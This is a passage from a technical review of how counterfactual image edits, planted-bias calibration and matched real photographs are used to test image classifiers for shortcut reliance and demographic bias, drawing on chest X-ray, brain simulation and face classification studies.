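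Feedback accuracy is the share of true counterfactuals. It depends on the search as well as on how biased the classifier is. For example, a search that favors small edits may change the watermark even when changing the mouth would also have flipped the classifier's prediction.

Delzer and Bender tested whether false counterfactuals could help correct a classifier, which gives indirect evidence that the search finds the right features. They used counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which adds the false counterfactuals to the training data with their original labels and then trains the classifier further. The training sets were difficult because most contained only 800 images, with as few as eight for a rare combination such as a smiling face with a faint watermark.

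They measured accuracy separately for each combination of class and incidental feature, then averaged the results. Of the five correction methods, CFKD had the highest average in six of nine cases. It raised the average from 51.3% to 79.6% on one version of the watermark problem and from 59.4% to 86.6% on another. On one set of tissue images, where the incidental feature was a color cast that differed between hospitals, the average stayed at 75.4% and accuracy on the worst combination fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

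These results probably overstate how well the method would work for a feature nobody knows about. A second classifier, rather than a person, sorted the edits into true and false. Delzer and Bender had trained this classifier on images in which the incidental feature was equally common in both classes. Balancing the images this way requires knowing the feature beforehand. Bender also helped develop CFKD and the search it used.

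The study also tried Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which needs no generator. SpRAy makes a heatmap for each image showing which parts influenced the classifier, then groups similar heatmaps. A person inspects the groups for signs that the classifier uses different features in different images. SpRAy worked well on simple artificial images in which the incidental feature was background brightness. But when a hair-color classifier was trained on photographs in which most blond people were women, SpRAy could not separate the images by gender, which appears in many parts of a face and so is hard to identify from a heatmap.

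However, SpRAy found two features that Delzer and Bender had not planned to study. It often grouped the hair-color images by background color, and it grouped some of the tissue images by a black bar that covered part of the picture and happened to appear in only one class. Nobody had labeled either feature, so the study could not measure how much the classifiers relied on them. A tester could measure the hair-color classifier's reliance on the background by changing only the background in each portrait.

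## Trying the test on classifiers with known faults

A matched-pair test of an ordinary classifier might give a flip rate of 8%, but nobody knows what the rate should have been. Faulty edits can inflate it, and weak edits can lower it. To check how far to trust the test, a tester can try it on classifiers with a planted bias. The tester builds training sets in which an incidental feature accompanies the correct label to a chosen degree, trains a classifier on each set, and runs the same test on all of them. A good test should detect the bias, give higher values when the bias is stronger, and report no bias when there is none.

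### Ten levels of bias in chest X-rays

Xing and colleagues did this with RadCF, their generator of edited X-rays. The classifiers had to detect effusion, and the incidental feature was the view, front-to-back (AP) or back-to-front (PA). From the NIH collection they drew ten training sets of about 4,900 to 5,900 scans each. The bias level, which ran from 0.50 to 0.95, was the intended share of effusion cases with a PA view. At higher levels, the view predicts effusion better:

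| Bias level | Effusion rate in AP scans | Effusion rate in PA scans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9.9% | 17.9% |
| 0.75 | 3.8% | 39.7% |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 81.0% |

At each level, Xing and colleagues trained a standard image network five times, leaving out a different fifth of the patients each time. They then used RadCF to switch the view of every test scan and counted how often the classifier's prediction changed. The rate rose from 11% at the lowest level to 47% at the highest.

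The rank correlation between bias level and change rate was 0.94, where 1 would mean that every increase in bias raised the rate. If Xing and colleagues calculated it from the ten average rates, some of those rates must be out of order. For example, the correlation would be 0.94 if the first and second rates were swapped, the third and fourth were swapped, and so on. The test can therefore distinguish a weak bias from a strong one, but it may not separate two neighboring levels.

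The change rate stayed flat across the ten levels for the control scans, which were only mirrored, shifted slightly and recolored, so the biased classifiers weren't just more sensitive to any disturbance. Traces left by the generator are also unlikely to explain the rise, because the same generator edited the scans at every level.

On real scans, the classifiers' AUC stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, and Xing and colleagues conclude that standard accuracy measures can miss this kind of shortcut. The danger is probably greater than these figures suggest. In the most biased training set, a rule that labels every PA scan "effusion" and every AP scan "no effusion" would have an AUC of 0.96, so a classifier that had learned this shortcut should do very well on test scans with the same imbalance. But the AUC fell as the training bias increased, so the real test scans almost certainly had a weaker imbalance.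 If a hospital's test scans shared the imbalance of its training scans, the AUC could rise as the classifier became more dependent on the view.

### What a rate of 11% means

The 11% at the lowest level is not simply a false alarm rate, because effusion was still nearly twice as common in PA scans as in AP scans at that level, which gave the classifiers some reason to use the view. Some edits may also have added or removed an effusion, in which case a good classifier should change its answer. On a borderline scan, a classifier may change its answer in response to almost any edit.

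The experiment can't show how much each of these contributed. So a tester who measures 11% on a single classifier can't conclude that it relies on the view, and one who measures 20% needs to know how much the rate varies among classifiers trained without the bias.

A further experiment by Xing and colleagues suggests that it varies a lot. They trained new classifiers at three bias levels to compare ways of reducing the reliance on the view, and measured these change rates:

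| Training data | Level 0.50 | Level 0.75 | Level 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 7.0% | 25.3% | 59.3% |
| Rare combinations duplicated | 21.4% | 30.7% | 46.8% |
| Scans cropped, rotated and recolored | 8.8% | 26.3% | 65.5% |
| Scans with switched views added | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.5% |

At level 0.50, duplicating scans with rare combinations of view and effusion tripled the change rate, to 21.4%. Untreated classifiers had a similar rate, 25.3%, at level 0.75, where effusion was ten times as common in PA scans as in AP scans. So a rate in the low twenties could come from a strong planted bias or from a different way of preparing nearly unbiased data.

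The untreated rate at the highest level is 59.3% here and 47% in the ten-level experiment because Xing and colleagues trained separate classifiers for this comparison, with training sets standardized at twice the original size. The rate also varied among the five training runs, with a standard deviation of 19.7 percentage points. That gives the average a standard error of about 9 points, so the 12-point difference could easily be due to chance.

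Adding scans with switched views kept the change rate near 10% at every level, as expected if the remedy works and the test measures reliance on the view. But the remedy barely improved performance on real scans, raising the AUC at the highest level from 0.703 to 0.712. The classifiers may have stopped using the view without learning to recognize effusion any better, or they may have partly learned to ignore the way this type of generator changes a scan. Testing with a separately trained generator makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it, because both generators used the same basic method.

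### A test that accepts or rejects a classifier

*AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2025) turns the comparison of matched images into a statistical test. A diffusion model makes several versions of a chest X-ray with the same latent code but different values of the patient's self-reported race. The null hypothesis is that race does not affect the classifier's predictions, a property called counterfactual invariance. The test rejects the classifier as biased if the evidence against this hypothesis is strong enough.

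Let $\hat y$ be the prediction, $a$ the attribute and $z$ everything else about the image. The proof behind the test starts from the condition

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat y\mid a,z]-\mathbb{E}[\hat y\mid z]\big)^2\Big]=0$$

This is the average variance between versions of the same scan. If the classifier gives three equally weighted versions probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their variance is about 0.027. If it gives all three 0.6, the variance is zero.

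Anyone implementing the test should start from this condition instead of the formula in the published theorem. The theorem multiplies a prediction by its probability for one version and compares the result with the sum of these products over all versions. With three races, a classifier that ignores race would fail because the sum is three times the single product. In place of the sum, the formula should multiply the prediction for one version by the average probability over all versions.

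To calibrate the test, Ma and colleagues trained 1,000 classifiers, including decision trees and support vector machines, on simulated lists of 32 numbers instead of images. Because the researchers had written the simulation, they could calculate exactly how each classifier's predictions would change with the attribute. They scored each classifier by the share of cases in which setting the attribute left the expected prediction unchanged, and counted any that scored below 0.8 as biased.

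Averaged over six versions of the simulation, the test rejected 96.1% of the biased classifiers and 22.0% of the nearly invariant ones, at a significance level of 5%. The 22.0% includes correct detections of small biases as well as false alarms, because the test is for exact invariance. A classifier with a score of 0.85, for example, still changes its prediction in 15% of cases, so the test should reject it.

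A rejection is weak evidence of a large bias if most classifiers are nearly invariant. Suppose 20 of 100 classifiers have a large bias. The test will reject about 19 of them and about 18 of the other 80, so only about half of the rejected classifiers will have a large bias. If 50 of the 100 have a large bias, that share rises to 81%.

Ma and colleagues compared their method with two tests that use no paired images. Demographic parity requires the classifier to give positive answers equally often in every group, while equality of opportunity requires it to detect the condition equally often among the people in each group who have it. Both tests missed many more of the biased classifiers than their method did, and their rejection rates often did not fall as the classifiers became less biased. Two other methods that used generated pairs did better but still rejected at least 25% of the nearly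 invariant classifiers in several versions of the simulation.

The simulation probably favored paired tests. The attribute changed how the hidden features combined into the 32 numbers, but left the average of each number the same in both groups. A classifier could therefore make very different predictions for the same case under the two attribute values and still give positive answers about equally often in each group. Demographic parity would more easily detect a bias that consistently lowered one group's scores. Ma and colleagues also used a paired t-test for the two group comparisons, although the groups contain different cases with no natural pairing.

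Ma and colleagues then tested 100 disease classifiers on each of two collections of real X-rays. The test rejected 96.3% and 95.7% of the more biased classifiers, and 15.3% and 14.7% of the least biased. These results are weaker evidence because the researchers had to use their own generator to estimate how biased each classifier was. If the generator adds something that looks like disease when it changes race, the test and the estimate will both count the classifier's response as bias. The 100 classifiers also came from only ten networks, each saved at ten points in training, so they provide less independent evidence than 100 separately trained networks would.

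### Simulated scans with a known counterfactual

Researchers can make both versions of a simulated image, whereas nobody has the X-ray that a hospital would have taken of a real patient from the other side at the same moment. Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, use a program called SimBA, which deforms an average brain scan into many different brains. It can then deform one small region to represent a disease and another to act as an incidental feature. The same simulated person can therefore appear with and without the incidental feature, with everything else identical by construction.

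They made 2,002 such brains in three versions. One version had no incidental feature. In the other two, 70% of the diseased brains and 30% of the healthy ones had an extra deformation, either next to the diseased region or in the opposite half of the brain. They trained the same network on each version, with the same starting weights and the same split into training and test scans, and repeated this for five sets of starting weights.

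The networks learned to use the deformation as a sign of disease. When the deformation was near the diseased region, they detected disease more often in brains that had it than in brains that didn't, and this gap was 22 percentage points larger than in the version without a bias. When the deformation was distant, the gap was 17 points larger. Overall accuracy rose from 84.8% without a bias to 87.7% with the nearby deformation and 86.8% with the distant one, because the deformation also predicted disease in the test scans.

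The version without a bias served as a baseline to correct for chance differences between the groups. The gap in detection was 16.3 points with the distant deformation and −1.0 points among the same simulated people without any deformation, so the deformation accounted for 17.3 points. With real patients, there would be no such baseline.

The two deformations had the same correlation with disease but affected the networks differently, perhaps because one was closer to the diseased region or easier to detect. The strength of a feature's correlation with disease in the training set is therefore only a rough guide to how much a classifier relies on that feature. In Xing and colleagues' experiment, a classifier that used only the view would have changed its answer on every successfully edited scan, far more often than 47%. The correlations planted in the ten-level experiment are known, but nobody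 knows exactly how much the classifiers came to rely on them.

Simulated scans can also expose errors by the generator. Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues, in *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models*, trained two generators to add a deformation to SimBA scans and compared each edited scan with the true one. Let $d$ be the true change, pixel by pixel, and $\tilde d$ the change the generator made. Effectiveness measures how much of the right change it made, and amplification how much it changed in other directions:

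$$E=\frac{\tilde d\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2},\qquad A=\sqrt{\lVert\tilde d\rVert^2-E^2\lVert d\rVert^2}$$

A perfect edit has $E=1$ and $A=0$. Suppose the true change to a two-pixel image is $(4,0)$ and the generator makes the change $(3,1)$. Then $E=0.75$, because the generator has made three quarters of the intended change, and $A=1$, because it has also made an unintended change of size 1.

A hierarchical autoencoder (HVAE) was the better generator by these measures. Most of its edits had an effectiveness near 1, while the other generator, MACAW, made edits that varied more and included larger unintended changes. But a classifier trained to detect the deformation found it in 98.0% of MACAW's edited scans and only 83.9% of the HVAE's. Such a classifier is often the only check available on real scans, and a researcher who relied on it here would have chosen MACAW, the worse generator.

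A direct calibration would combine the two SimBA studies. The tester would plant a bias in a classifier, then measure its flip rate on both the true pairs and generated pairs. If the flip rate were 12% on the true pairs and 20% on the generated pairs, imperfect edits would account for the eight-percentage-point difference.

Libert-Scott, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuroimaging Simulation Framework for Developing and Evaluating Causal AI*, extend SimBA so that a researcher can set the volume of a chosen brain region. In the five regions they report, the average error was between 0.3% and 2.7% of the region's volume. Other regions also change slightly, because a structure that grows inside a skull of fixed size displaces its neighbors. A classifier might respond to those changes, so even a true pair may not isolate a single region.

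### A minimal calibration

A tester who wants to know whether a gender classifier relies on hair length can calibrate the test as follows:

1. Gather real photographs of men and women with short and long hair. Build training sets of equal size with no correlation between hair length and gender, a moderate one and a strong one. Count the combinations to confirm that the first set really has no correlation.
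2. Train several classifiers on each set from different starting weights, using the same type of network and training procedure as the classifier under test where possible.
3. Measure each classifier's error rates on real photographs with equal numbers of all four combinations. The gap between short-haired and long-haired women, for example, gives an estimate of reliance that doesn't depend on the generator.
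4. Run the same matched pairs and control edits through every classifier.
5. Check whether the flip rate rises with the gap measured in step 3, and find the weakest bias that clearly exceeds the range of the uncorrelated classifiers.
6. Compare the classifier under test with that range.

With 19 uncorrelated classifiers, the last step becomes a simple significance test. If the classifier under test doesn't differ from them in any relevant way, it has a one in 20 chance of having the highest flip rate. This comparison is less reliable for a commercial classifier whose training procedure is secret, because the procedure can change the flip rate, as duplicating the rare X-rays did.

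### From planted biases to natural ones

Planted biases are usually strong. Even at 0.55, Xing and colleagues' second-lowest level, effusion was two and a half times as common in PA scans as in AP scans. A high rank correlation over the whole range can come mainly from the strongest levels, so it doesn't show that the test would detect weaker biases.

The planted feature also tends to be one that the generator handles well. RadCF, for example, changed the view much more reliably than it added or removed an effusion. Calibrating the test with the view is therefore little evidence of how well it would work for a small, local feature. Similarly, success with hair length wouldn't show that a face generator can isolate the effect of earrings.

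Natural biases may also involve several features at once. Stanley and colleagues chose a single known deformation for each trial, and caution that their results probably won't carry over directly to real scans, where many biases interact and some are invisible to people. A classifier trained on hospital data might seem to use the view but respond to the tubes and monitoring wires that often appear in scans of very sick patients. If the generator leaves these in place when it switches the view, the test will miss the classifier's reliance on them. Planting a correlation with the view alone wouldn't reveal this problem, so the tester would also need to train classifiers on scans in which the tubes predict the label and the view doesn't, and check that switching the view leaves their answers unchanged.

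## How the results compare with those from real-world test sets

Tests on generated faces and on photographs of real people can lead to opposite conclusions about why a classifier fails. In the best-known case, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that commercial gender classifiers made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on anyone else. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) tested two classifiers on generated faces and concluded that skin tone had a negligible effect. Both findings can be correct, because classifiers can make more errors on dark-skinned women for reasons other than skin tone, but it is less certain that Balakrishnan and colleagues found the right reason.

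### The parliamentarians' portraits

Buolamwini and Gebru built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB) from 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from Iceland, Finland, Sweden, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa. They sorted the portraits by gender and by skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use. The portraits are similar in pose, lighting and expression, so those factors are unlikely to explain differences in error rates between the groups. The three commercial systems misclassified up to 34.7% of the dark-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of the light-skinned men.

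*Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) points out that all three systems did worst on dark-skinned women, while one of them did best on dark-skinned men. Dark skin therefore wasn't always associated with more errors, which hints that something else about the women's portraits may matter.

Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two gender classifiers using the standard ResNet-50 network, one on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a dataset designed to be better balanced. On a replica of PPB, both did worst on dark-skinned women, as the commercial systems had. The researchers then ran both classifiers on 5,335 generated adult faces from their transects.

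On the generated faces, the classifiers had higher error rates for women with short hair than for women with long hair. Among faces of the same gender and hair length, changing the skin tone had no consistent effect on error rates. In a regression on all the rated attributes, facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age had significant effects on errors, while skin tone had a negligible effect. Error rates on the generated faces were similar to or higher than those on PPB, so the effect of skin tone wasn't small merely because the generated faces were easy to classify.

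In both tests, the classifiers made more errors on women than on men. The size of that gap depends partly on the threshold, the score at which a classifier switches from one answer to the other, because moving it reduces errors on one group and increases them on the other. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that most errors were on women at the usual threshold of 0.5, but that overall error was lowest at 0.8.

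Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the disagreement about skin tone to hair length. In PPB, dark-skinned women tend to have short hair and light-skinned women long hair, so errors caused by short hair can look like errors caused by dark skin. The researchers therefore recommend training on more short-haired women and long-haired men of all races. They also recommend including more children, teenagers and possibly older people.

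### How far the generated faces support this explanation

The experiment is good evidence that hair length affects the two ResNet-50 classifiers, but Balakrishnan and colleagues did not run the commercial systems on the generated faces. They explained that companies can change their systems at any time, which makes results hard to reproduce, and that the ResNet-50 classifiers had shown comparable biases on PPB. However, two classifiers can have similar error rates for different reasons. A commercial system trained on other photographs might rely less on hair and more on makeup or face shape.

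The finding about skin tone also comes from changing skin tone alone, but the women in PPB differ in other ways too, because most of the dark-skinned women are of African descent and most of the light-skinned women are of European descent. A classifier that has trouble with facial features more common among African women will do badly on PPB even if changing only skin tone does not affect its output. This possibility is harder to rule out because StyleGAN2 tends to generate Caucasian-looking faces and may rarely produce the features that cause the errors.

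The unrated earrings and the regression could also have hidden an effect of skin tone. The regression gave skin tone a single coefficient for all faces, but Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that skin tone and hair length did not combine additively. An effect limited to some combinations could therefore partly disappear in the average.

Hair in the transects ranged from short to medium length. If many of the African parliamentarians wear their hair closer to the scalp than any of the generated women, the experiment may underestimate how much hair contributes to the errors on PPB.

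### Changing skin tone in the portraits themselves

An earlier experiment avoids some of these problems because it used a commercial system and photographs of real people. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018) tested the gender classifier in IBM's Watson, one of the three systems in *Gender Shades*. Most of the researchers worked at IBM. On 1,204 portraits from the same six parliaments, Watson misclassified 17.5% of the dark-skinned women, 1.5% of the light-skinned women and less than 1% of the men in either skin-tone group.

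They found that nearly all the variation in skin type in these portraits was in the brightness of the skin pixels, with little in their hue, so they changed only the brightness to alter a person's skin tone. One method shifted the brightness of the image by a constant amount. A slower method, optimal transport, reshaped the distribution of brightness to match a target skin type and gave more realistic pictures.

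Watson's scores ran from 0 for female to 1 for male. Lightening the skin of the dark-skinned women changed the score by at most 0.1 for 86.6% of them when done with the simple shift, and for 76.6% when done with optimal transport. Darkening the skin of the light-skinned women had even less effect. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself has minimal effect on the answers.

Their own figures support a slightly weaker conclusion. With optimal transport, the 95% confidence interval for the average change among dark-skinned women ran from −0.071 to −0.003, which excludes zero. Watson misclassified about 37 of the 212 dark-skinned women before lightening, and lightening corrected nine of these errors, or about a quarter. If it introduced no new ones, the error rate fell by about four percentage points, which is noticeable but much smaller than the 16-point gap between dark-skinned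 and light-skinned women. With the simple shift, lightening corrected only five errors.

### Testing the hair explanation on Watson

Muthukumar and colleagues also noticed that most of the misclassified dark-skinned women had short hair, so they labeled all the women's hair as short or long. Watson made these errors:

| | Short hair | Long hair | Share with short hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned women | 25% | 8% | 72% |
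| Light-skinned women | 10% | 0.5% | 46% |

Short-haired women have higher error rates in both groups, which is consistent with the hair explanation. But hair length can't be the whole explanation, because dark-skinned and light-skinned women with the same hair length still have different error rates. The gap is 15 percentage points among short-haired women and 7.5 among long-haired women.

The table also allows an estimate of how much of the gap comes from hair length. With their actual hair lengths, the two groups have error rates of about 20% and 5%. If half the women in each group had short hair, the rates would be about 16.5% and 5.3%. The gap would shrink from about 15 points to 11, so the difference in hair length accounts for about a quarter of it. This estimate is rough because the table doesn't quite match the overall error rates of 17.5% and 1.5%.

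The comparison also depends on what counts as short hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues found almost no light-skinned women with short hair in PPB, while Muthukumar and colleagues put the share at 46% in a very similar collection. The second group must have counted much longer hair as short. If the light-skinned women in this category mostly had chin-length hair and the dark-skinned women mostly had cropped hair, hair length could explain part of the 15-point gap among short-haired women. Measuring hair length on a finer scale would help to settle this.

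In a further test, Muthukumar and colleagues cropped the portraits so that no hair was visible and classified them with new models trained on cropped faces. One model used features from a Watson service and misclassified 33.7% of the dark-skinned women and 19.4% of the light-skinned women. Other models used features from a network trained on a different collection, and their error rates for the two groups differed by 15 or 20 percentage points, depending on a setting. Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that hair length is not the cause of the unequal accuracy.

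The evidence doesn't support that conclusion for the original system. The cropped pictures show that a large gap can arise without hair, but the models that classified them could never have relied on hair. The images given to Watson included hair, which may have affected its classifications. A direct test would change the hair in the original portraits without changing the face. Muthukumar and colleagues considered this too difficult in 2018, but current image-editing tools could probably do it well enough.

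Their alternative explanation is differences in the lips, eyes and cheeks, including makeup. For each portrait, they searched for the smallest set of visible features sufficient for a classifier to give the same answer. For women, these were mostly reddened lips, eyes and cheekbones. However, the classifier was a simpler network that they trained on celebrities, who often wear more makeup than parliamentarians. This finding fits the results on generated faces, where makeup also affected the errors, but it doesn't show how much makeup or face shape contributed to Watson's errors.

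Two experiments with different methods found that skin tone alone has little effect on gender classifiers. Hair clearly matters for the two ResNet-50 classifiers, but it may explain only part of the gap for Watson.

### Two tests with different questions

Even if hair length explained everything, the high error rate for dark-skinned women in *Gender Shades* would still be correct. A group's error rate combines the effect of hair length, which matched pairs can measure, with how common each length is in the group:

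$$E_g = \sum_h P(h \mid g)\, e(h)$$

where $E_g$ is the error rate of group $g$, $P(h \mid g)$ is the share of its members with hair length $h$, and $e(h)$ is the error rate for that length.

Take again the hypothetical classifier that misclassifies 20% of women with short hair and 5% of women with long hair, whatever group they belong to. In group A, 30% of the women have short hair, and in group B, 60% do:

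| | Short hair | Long hair | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 70% | 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5% |
| Group B | 60% | 40% | 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14% |

A matched-pair test that changed only the visible signs of group membership would correctly find no effect, even though the classifier makes about one and a half times as many errors on women in group B.

According to Balakrishnan and colleagues, one advantage of experiments is that their results, unlike group error rates, don't depend on how common each attribute is in the population. They suggest combining the measured effects with a population's attributes to predict its error rates.

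The prediction works only if each feature has the same effect in every group. In the Watson data, the error rate for dark-skinned women is 17 percentage points higher among those with short hair, but for light-skinned women the difference is only 9.5 points. To predict the error rates, a tester would need a separate $e(h)$ for each group, and the gap would no longer come from hair length alone. Comparing the prediction with real error rates is still useful. If the gap predicted from hair length is four points and the gap in the photographs is 16, either other features matter or the generated faces don't represent the real ones well.

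### Face recognition on generated faces

In face recognition, results from generated faces and real photographs agree more closely, at least on whether the groups differ. A face recognition system decides whether two pictures show the same person. It can make a false match, accepting two different people as one, or a false non-match, rejecting two pictures of one person. As an example of a false non-match, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a phone that fails to recognize its owner, who can try again. But a false match in a search through a large collection can put the wrong person on a list for further investigation.

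*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* extends the work on transects to face recognition. The researchers generated 1,000 random faces with EG3D, a GAN that models the head in three dimensions, and kept 100 that were realistic and differed from one another. They made six versions of each, with a man and a woman for each of three apparent races (White, Black and East Asian). They varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of these 600 faces to produce 10,200 images.

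The researchers used these images to form 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show different people of the same race and gender. Observers' judgments again served as the correct answers. Nine annotators rated each pair on a five-step scale from "likely same" to "likely different", and the researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest ratings and averaged the other five. These judgments account for 432,000 of the benchmark's 555,000 annotations, and the rest describe single faces.

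All three publicly available recognition models tested had the lowest error rates on White faces. Their results on other groups depended on which attribute changed between the two pictures. When the pose changed, one model did much worse on Black women. When the age changed, all three did worst on Black men. Changes in lighting affected the groups more evenly, although one model did worse on Black and East Asian women.

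The design removes an important source of confusion in real test sets by giving every group the same changes of pose, lighting, age and expression. But the result depends on the annotators judging every group equally well. People tend to be better at telling apart faces from their own demographic group, and the researchers couldn't ensure that the annotators came from different parts of the world. If most of them were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces, more of the "correct" answers for those faces would be wrong, and the models would appear to make more errors on them. The ratings showed no sign of a difference between groups, which makes this less likely.

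Annotators might also have relied on hair, since two faces from the same starting point often have nearly identical hairstyles. The researchers removed the hair from the images and found similar trends.

The generator is another possible source of error. *On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets* (Colbois, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel, 2021) found that the people StyleGAN2 produces differ less from one another than real people do. If EG3D made Black faces especially similar to one another, a recognition model would confuse them more often even if it recognized real people of every group equally well. The annotators found no difference between groups in how similar the faces looked, but a recognition model may respond to similarities that people don't notice.

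### Face recognition on real photographs

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables were last updated in March 2025, measures similar differences in real photographs. For false matches, it compares high-quality portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It reports how many times higher the false match rate is in the worst group than in the best, and also compares specific groups, such as East Africa with Eastern Europe and women with men. For false non-matches, it compares good portraits with the lower-quality photographs that border officers take at airports.

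NIST attributes false matches and false non-matches to different causes. False match rates vary between groups even when the photos are good, because an algorithm gives systematically higher similarity scores to pairs of people from some groups. This can happen if its training data included too few people from those groups. False non-matches depend strongly on photo quality. Poor lighting can leave dark-skinned people underexposed, and a camera that isn't adjusted for height can photograph very tall or short people at an awkward angle.

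NIST's results support the finding from generated faces that recognition models can perform differently across groups even when all the pictures are good. But a badly adjusted airport camera can also cause a gate to reject travelers, and a generated benchmark would miss this effect unless its makers knew about it and reproduced it.

The sizes of the differences can't be compared directly. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that only three in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a false match. After the researchers removed unrealistic faces, the generated benchmark had 35,406 pairs of different people, which would produce about one false match across all six groups at NIST's rate. The benchmark can show differences at looser thresholds but is far too small to measure them at one this strict. NIST used 18.27 million photographs in its 2019 study of demographic effects.

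In real photographs, the conditions vary along with the demographic groups. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) found that the skin in photographs of African Americans was darker on average than in photographs of Caucasians. Pairs of very dark or very bright faces produced more false matches than pairs of medium brightness. The paper recommends adjusting the lighting for each person to reach a target brightness range, which contained only about 60% of the Caucasian images. Brightness in a photograph depends on both the lighting and the person's skin, so this comparison can't separate the two. A tester could separate them by relighting the same face.

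### Matching real photographs through a GAN

Singh, Balakrishnan and Perona (2021), in *Matched sample selection with GANs for mitigating attribute confounding*, use a GAN to find matched pairs among existing photographs instead of making new images. A tester comparing men and women, for example, looks for a man and a woman of similar age, skin tone, pose and background. Annotating every relevant attribute would be difficult, so the method matches photographs by their latent codes, which are similar for similar faces.

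Singh and colleagues worked with CelebA-HQ, which contains 30,000 photographs of 6,216 celebrities. They found a StyleGAN2 code $Z_i$ for each photograph $i$ and then chose the photograph with the closest code among people of the other perceived gender:

$$\text{match}(i)=\underset{j:\,A_j\neq A_i}{\arg\min}\;\lVert Z_i-Z_j\rVert$$

Here $A_i$ is the perceived gender in photograph $i$. The two people also had to look similar according to a face recognition model, because the latent codes alone captured pose and background better than race.

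This works only if the code represents the person well. To check this, Singh and colleagues showed people pairs of pictures and asked whether both were of the same celebrity or one was of a look-alike. People said "same" for 66.7% of the pairs containing a GAN reconstruction and 68.3% of the pairs of real photographs. The gap was slightly larger among people who knew the celebrity well (86.4% and 90.5%).

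The matching selected 1,000 photographs, half of people perceived as women and half as men. Differences between the two groups in race, age and smiling shrank considerably. Makeup stayed unbalanced, probably because CelebA-HQ contains very few men who wear it. Matching can select only existing photographs, so it can't supply a rare combination as a generator might.

Singh and colleagues used the photographs to test three face recognition models. They measured the difference each model computed between two photographs of the same person. The average difference was larger for women than for men, which makes false non-matches more likely for women. This gap grew after matching. Matching therefore doesn't always remove group differences, although the hair explanation for PPB might suggest that it would. In CelebA-HQ, other attributes seem to have hidden part of the gap.

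The remaining imbalance in makeup could explain some of the difference. A woman who wears heavy makeup in one photograph and none in the other may be harder to recognize, and few men in the collection change their appearance this way. One of the three models was also used in selecting the matches, which could affect its result. The other two showed the same pattern, so this is unlikely to explain the overall finding.

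When real photographs are matched by latent code, the classifier sees no traces of a generator, unlike in a test with generated images. But the two photographs in a pair still show different people. They can differ in any feature that the latent code represents poorly, such as a small piece of jewelry, and the tester has no edit to inspect.

### Collecting better photographs

A more direct way to improve real test sets is to recruit people to be photographed for them. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) introduced FHIBE, Sony AI's collection of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The participants gave informed consent, were paid, and can withdraw their photographs at any time. The researchers also reviewed 27 earlier collections and found mention of consent from the people shown in only four.

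FHIBE's participants reported their own pronouns, age and ancestry, so a tester can compare a system's answers with what people say about themselves. The dataset also records details such as hairstyle, hair type, facial marks, lighting and camera distance, so a tester can check many more alternative explanations than with PPB.

Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI* reports that some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her/hers" pronouns, and that testing with FHIBE identified the greater variability of their hairstyles as a factor. This is a correlation, since nobody changed the hairstyles, but it is a good reason to test those models with images that differ only in hair.

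Even a carefully collected test set can't include enough photographs of every combination of attributes. Sorting FHIBE by age group, pronouns, detailed ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups. The median group has nine photographs, too few for a reliable error rate. FHIBE is best suited to measuring differences between broad groups and finding possible causes, which a tester can then check with generated or edited images.

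### Running the same systems on both

Researchers can check whether a generated test set is a good substitute for a real one by running the same systems on both. Colbois and colleagues did this for face recognition. They used StyleGAN2 to generate an imitation of Multi-PIE, a collection of photographs showing each person with different lighting, expressions and poses. Each test used either 64 real people or 64 generated ones.

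To decide how far to change each generated face, the researchers found latent codes for the real photographs and measured how far those codes typically lay from the boundary for an attribute. They then moved the generated faces' codes by the same distance, so that the changes would be about as strong as the differences seen in real photographs.

They tested six recognition systems, two older ones (Gabor and LGBPHS) and four neural networks. The table shows false non-match rates with the threshold set to allow one false match in 1,000:

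| System | Lighting, real | Lighting, generated | Expression, real | Expression, generated | Pose, real | Pose, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor | 42% | 43% | 46% | 46% | 66% | 67% |
| LGBPHS | 43% | 30% | 42% | 38% | 72% | 67% |
| ArcFace | 11% | 12% | 30% | 25% | 55% | 51% |
| Inception-ResNet v1 | 5% | 9% | 14% | 50% | 50% | 47% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 7% | 8% | 15% | 45% | 26% | 44% |
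| ArcFace, retrained | 8% | 10% | 16% | 44% | 40% | 47% |

Colbois and colleagues conclude that the generated set often gives error rates and system rankings similar to those from real photographs. This is true of lighting, where only LGBPHS differed by more than five points. For expression, the rankings differed, and Inception-ResNet v1 had the lowest error rate on the real photographs but the highest on the generated ones. Editing a generated face's expression may also have made it look like someone else, in which case the better systems correctly rejected the match.

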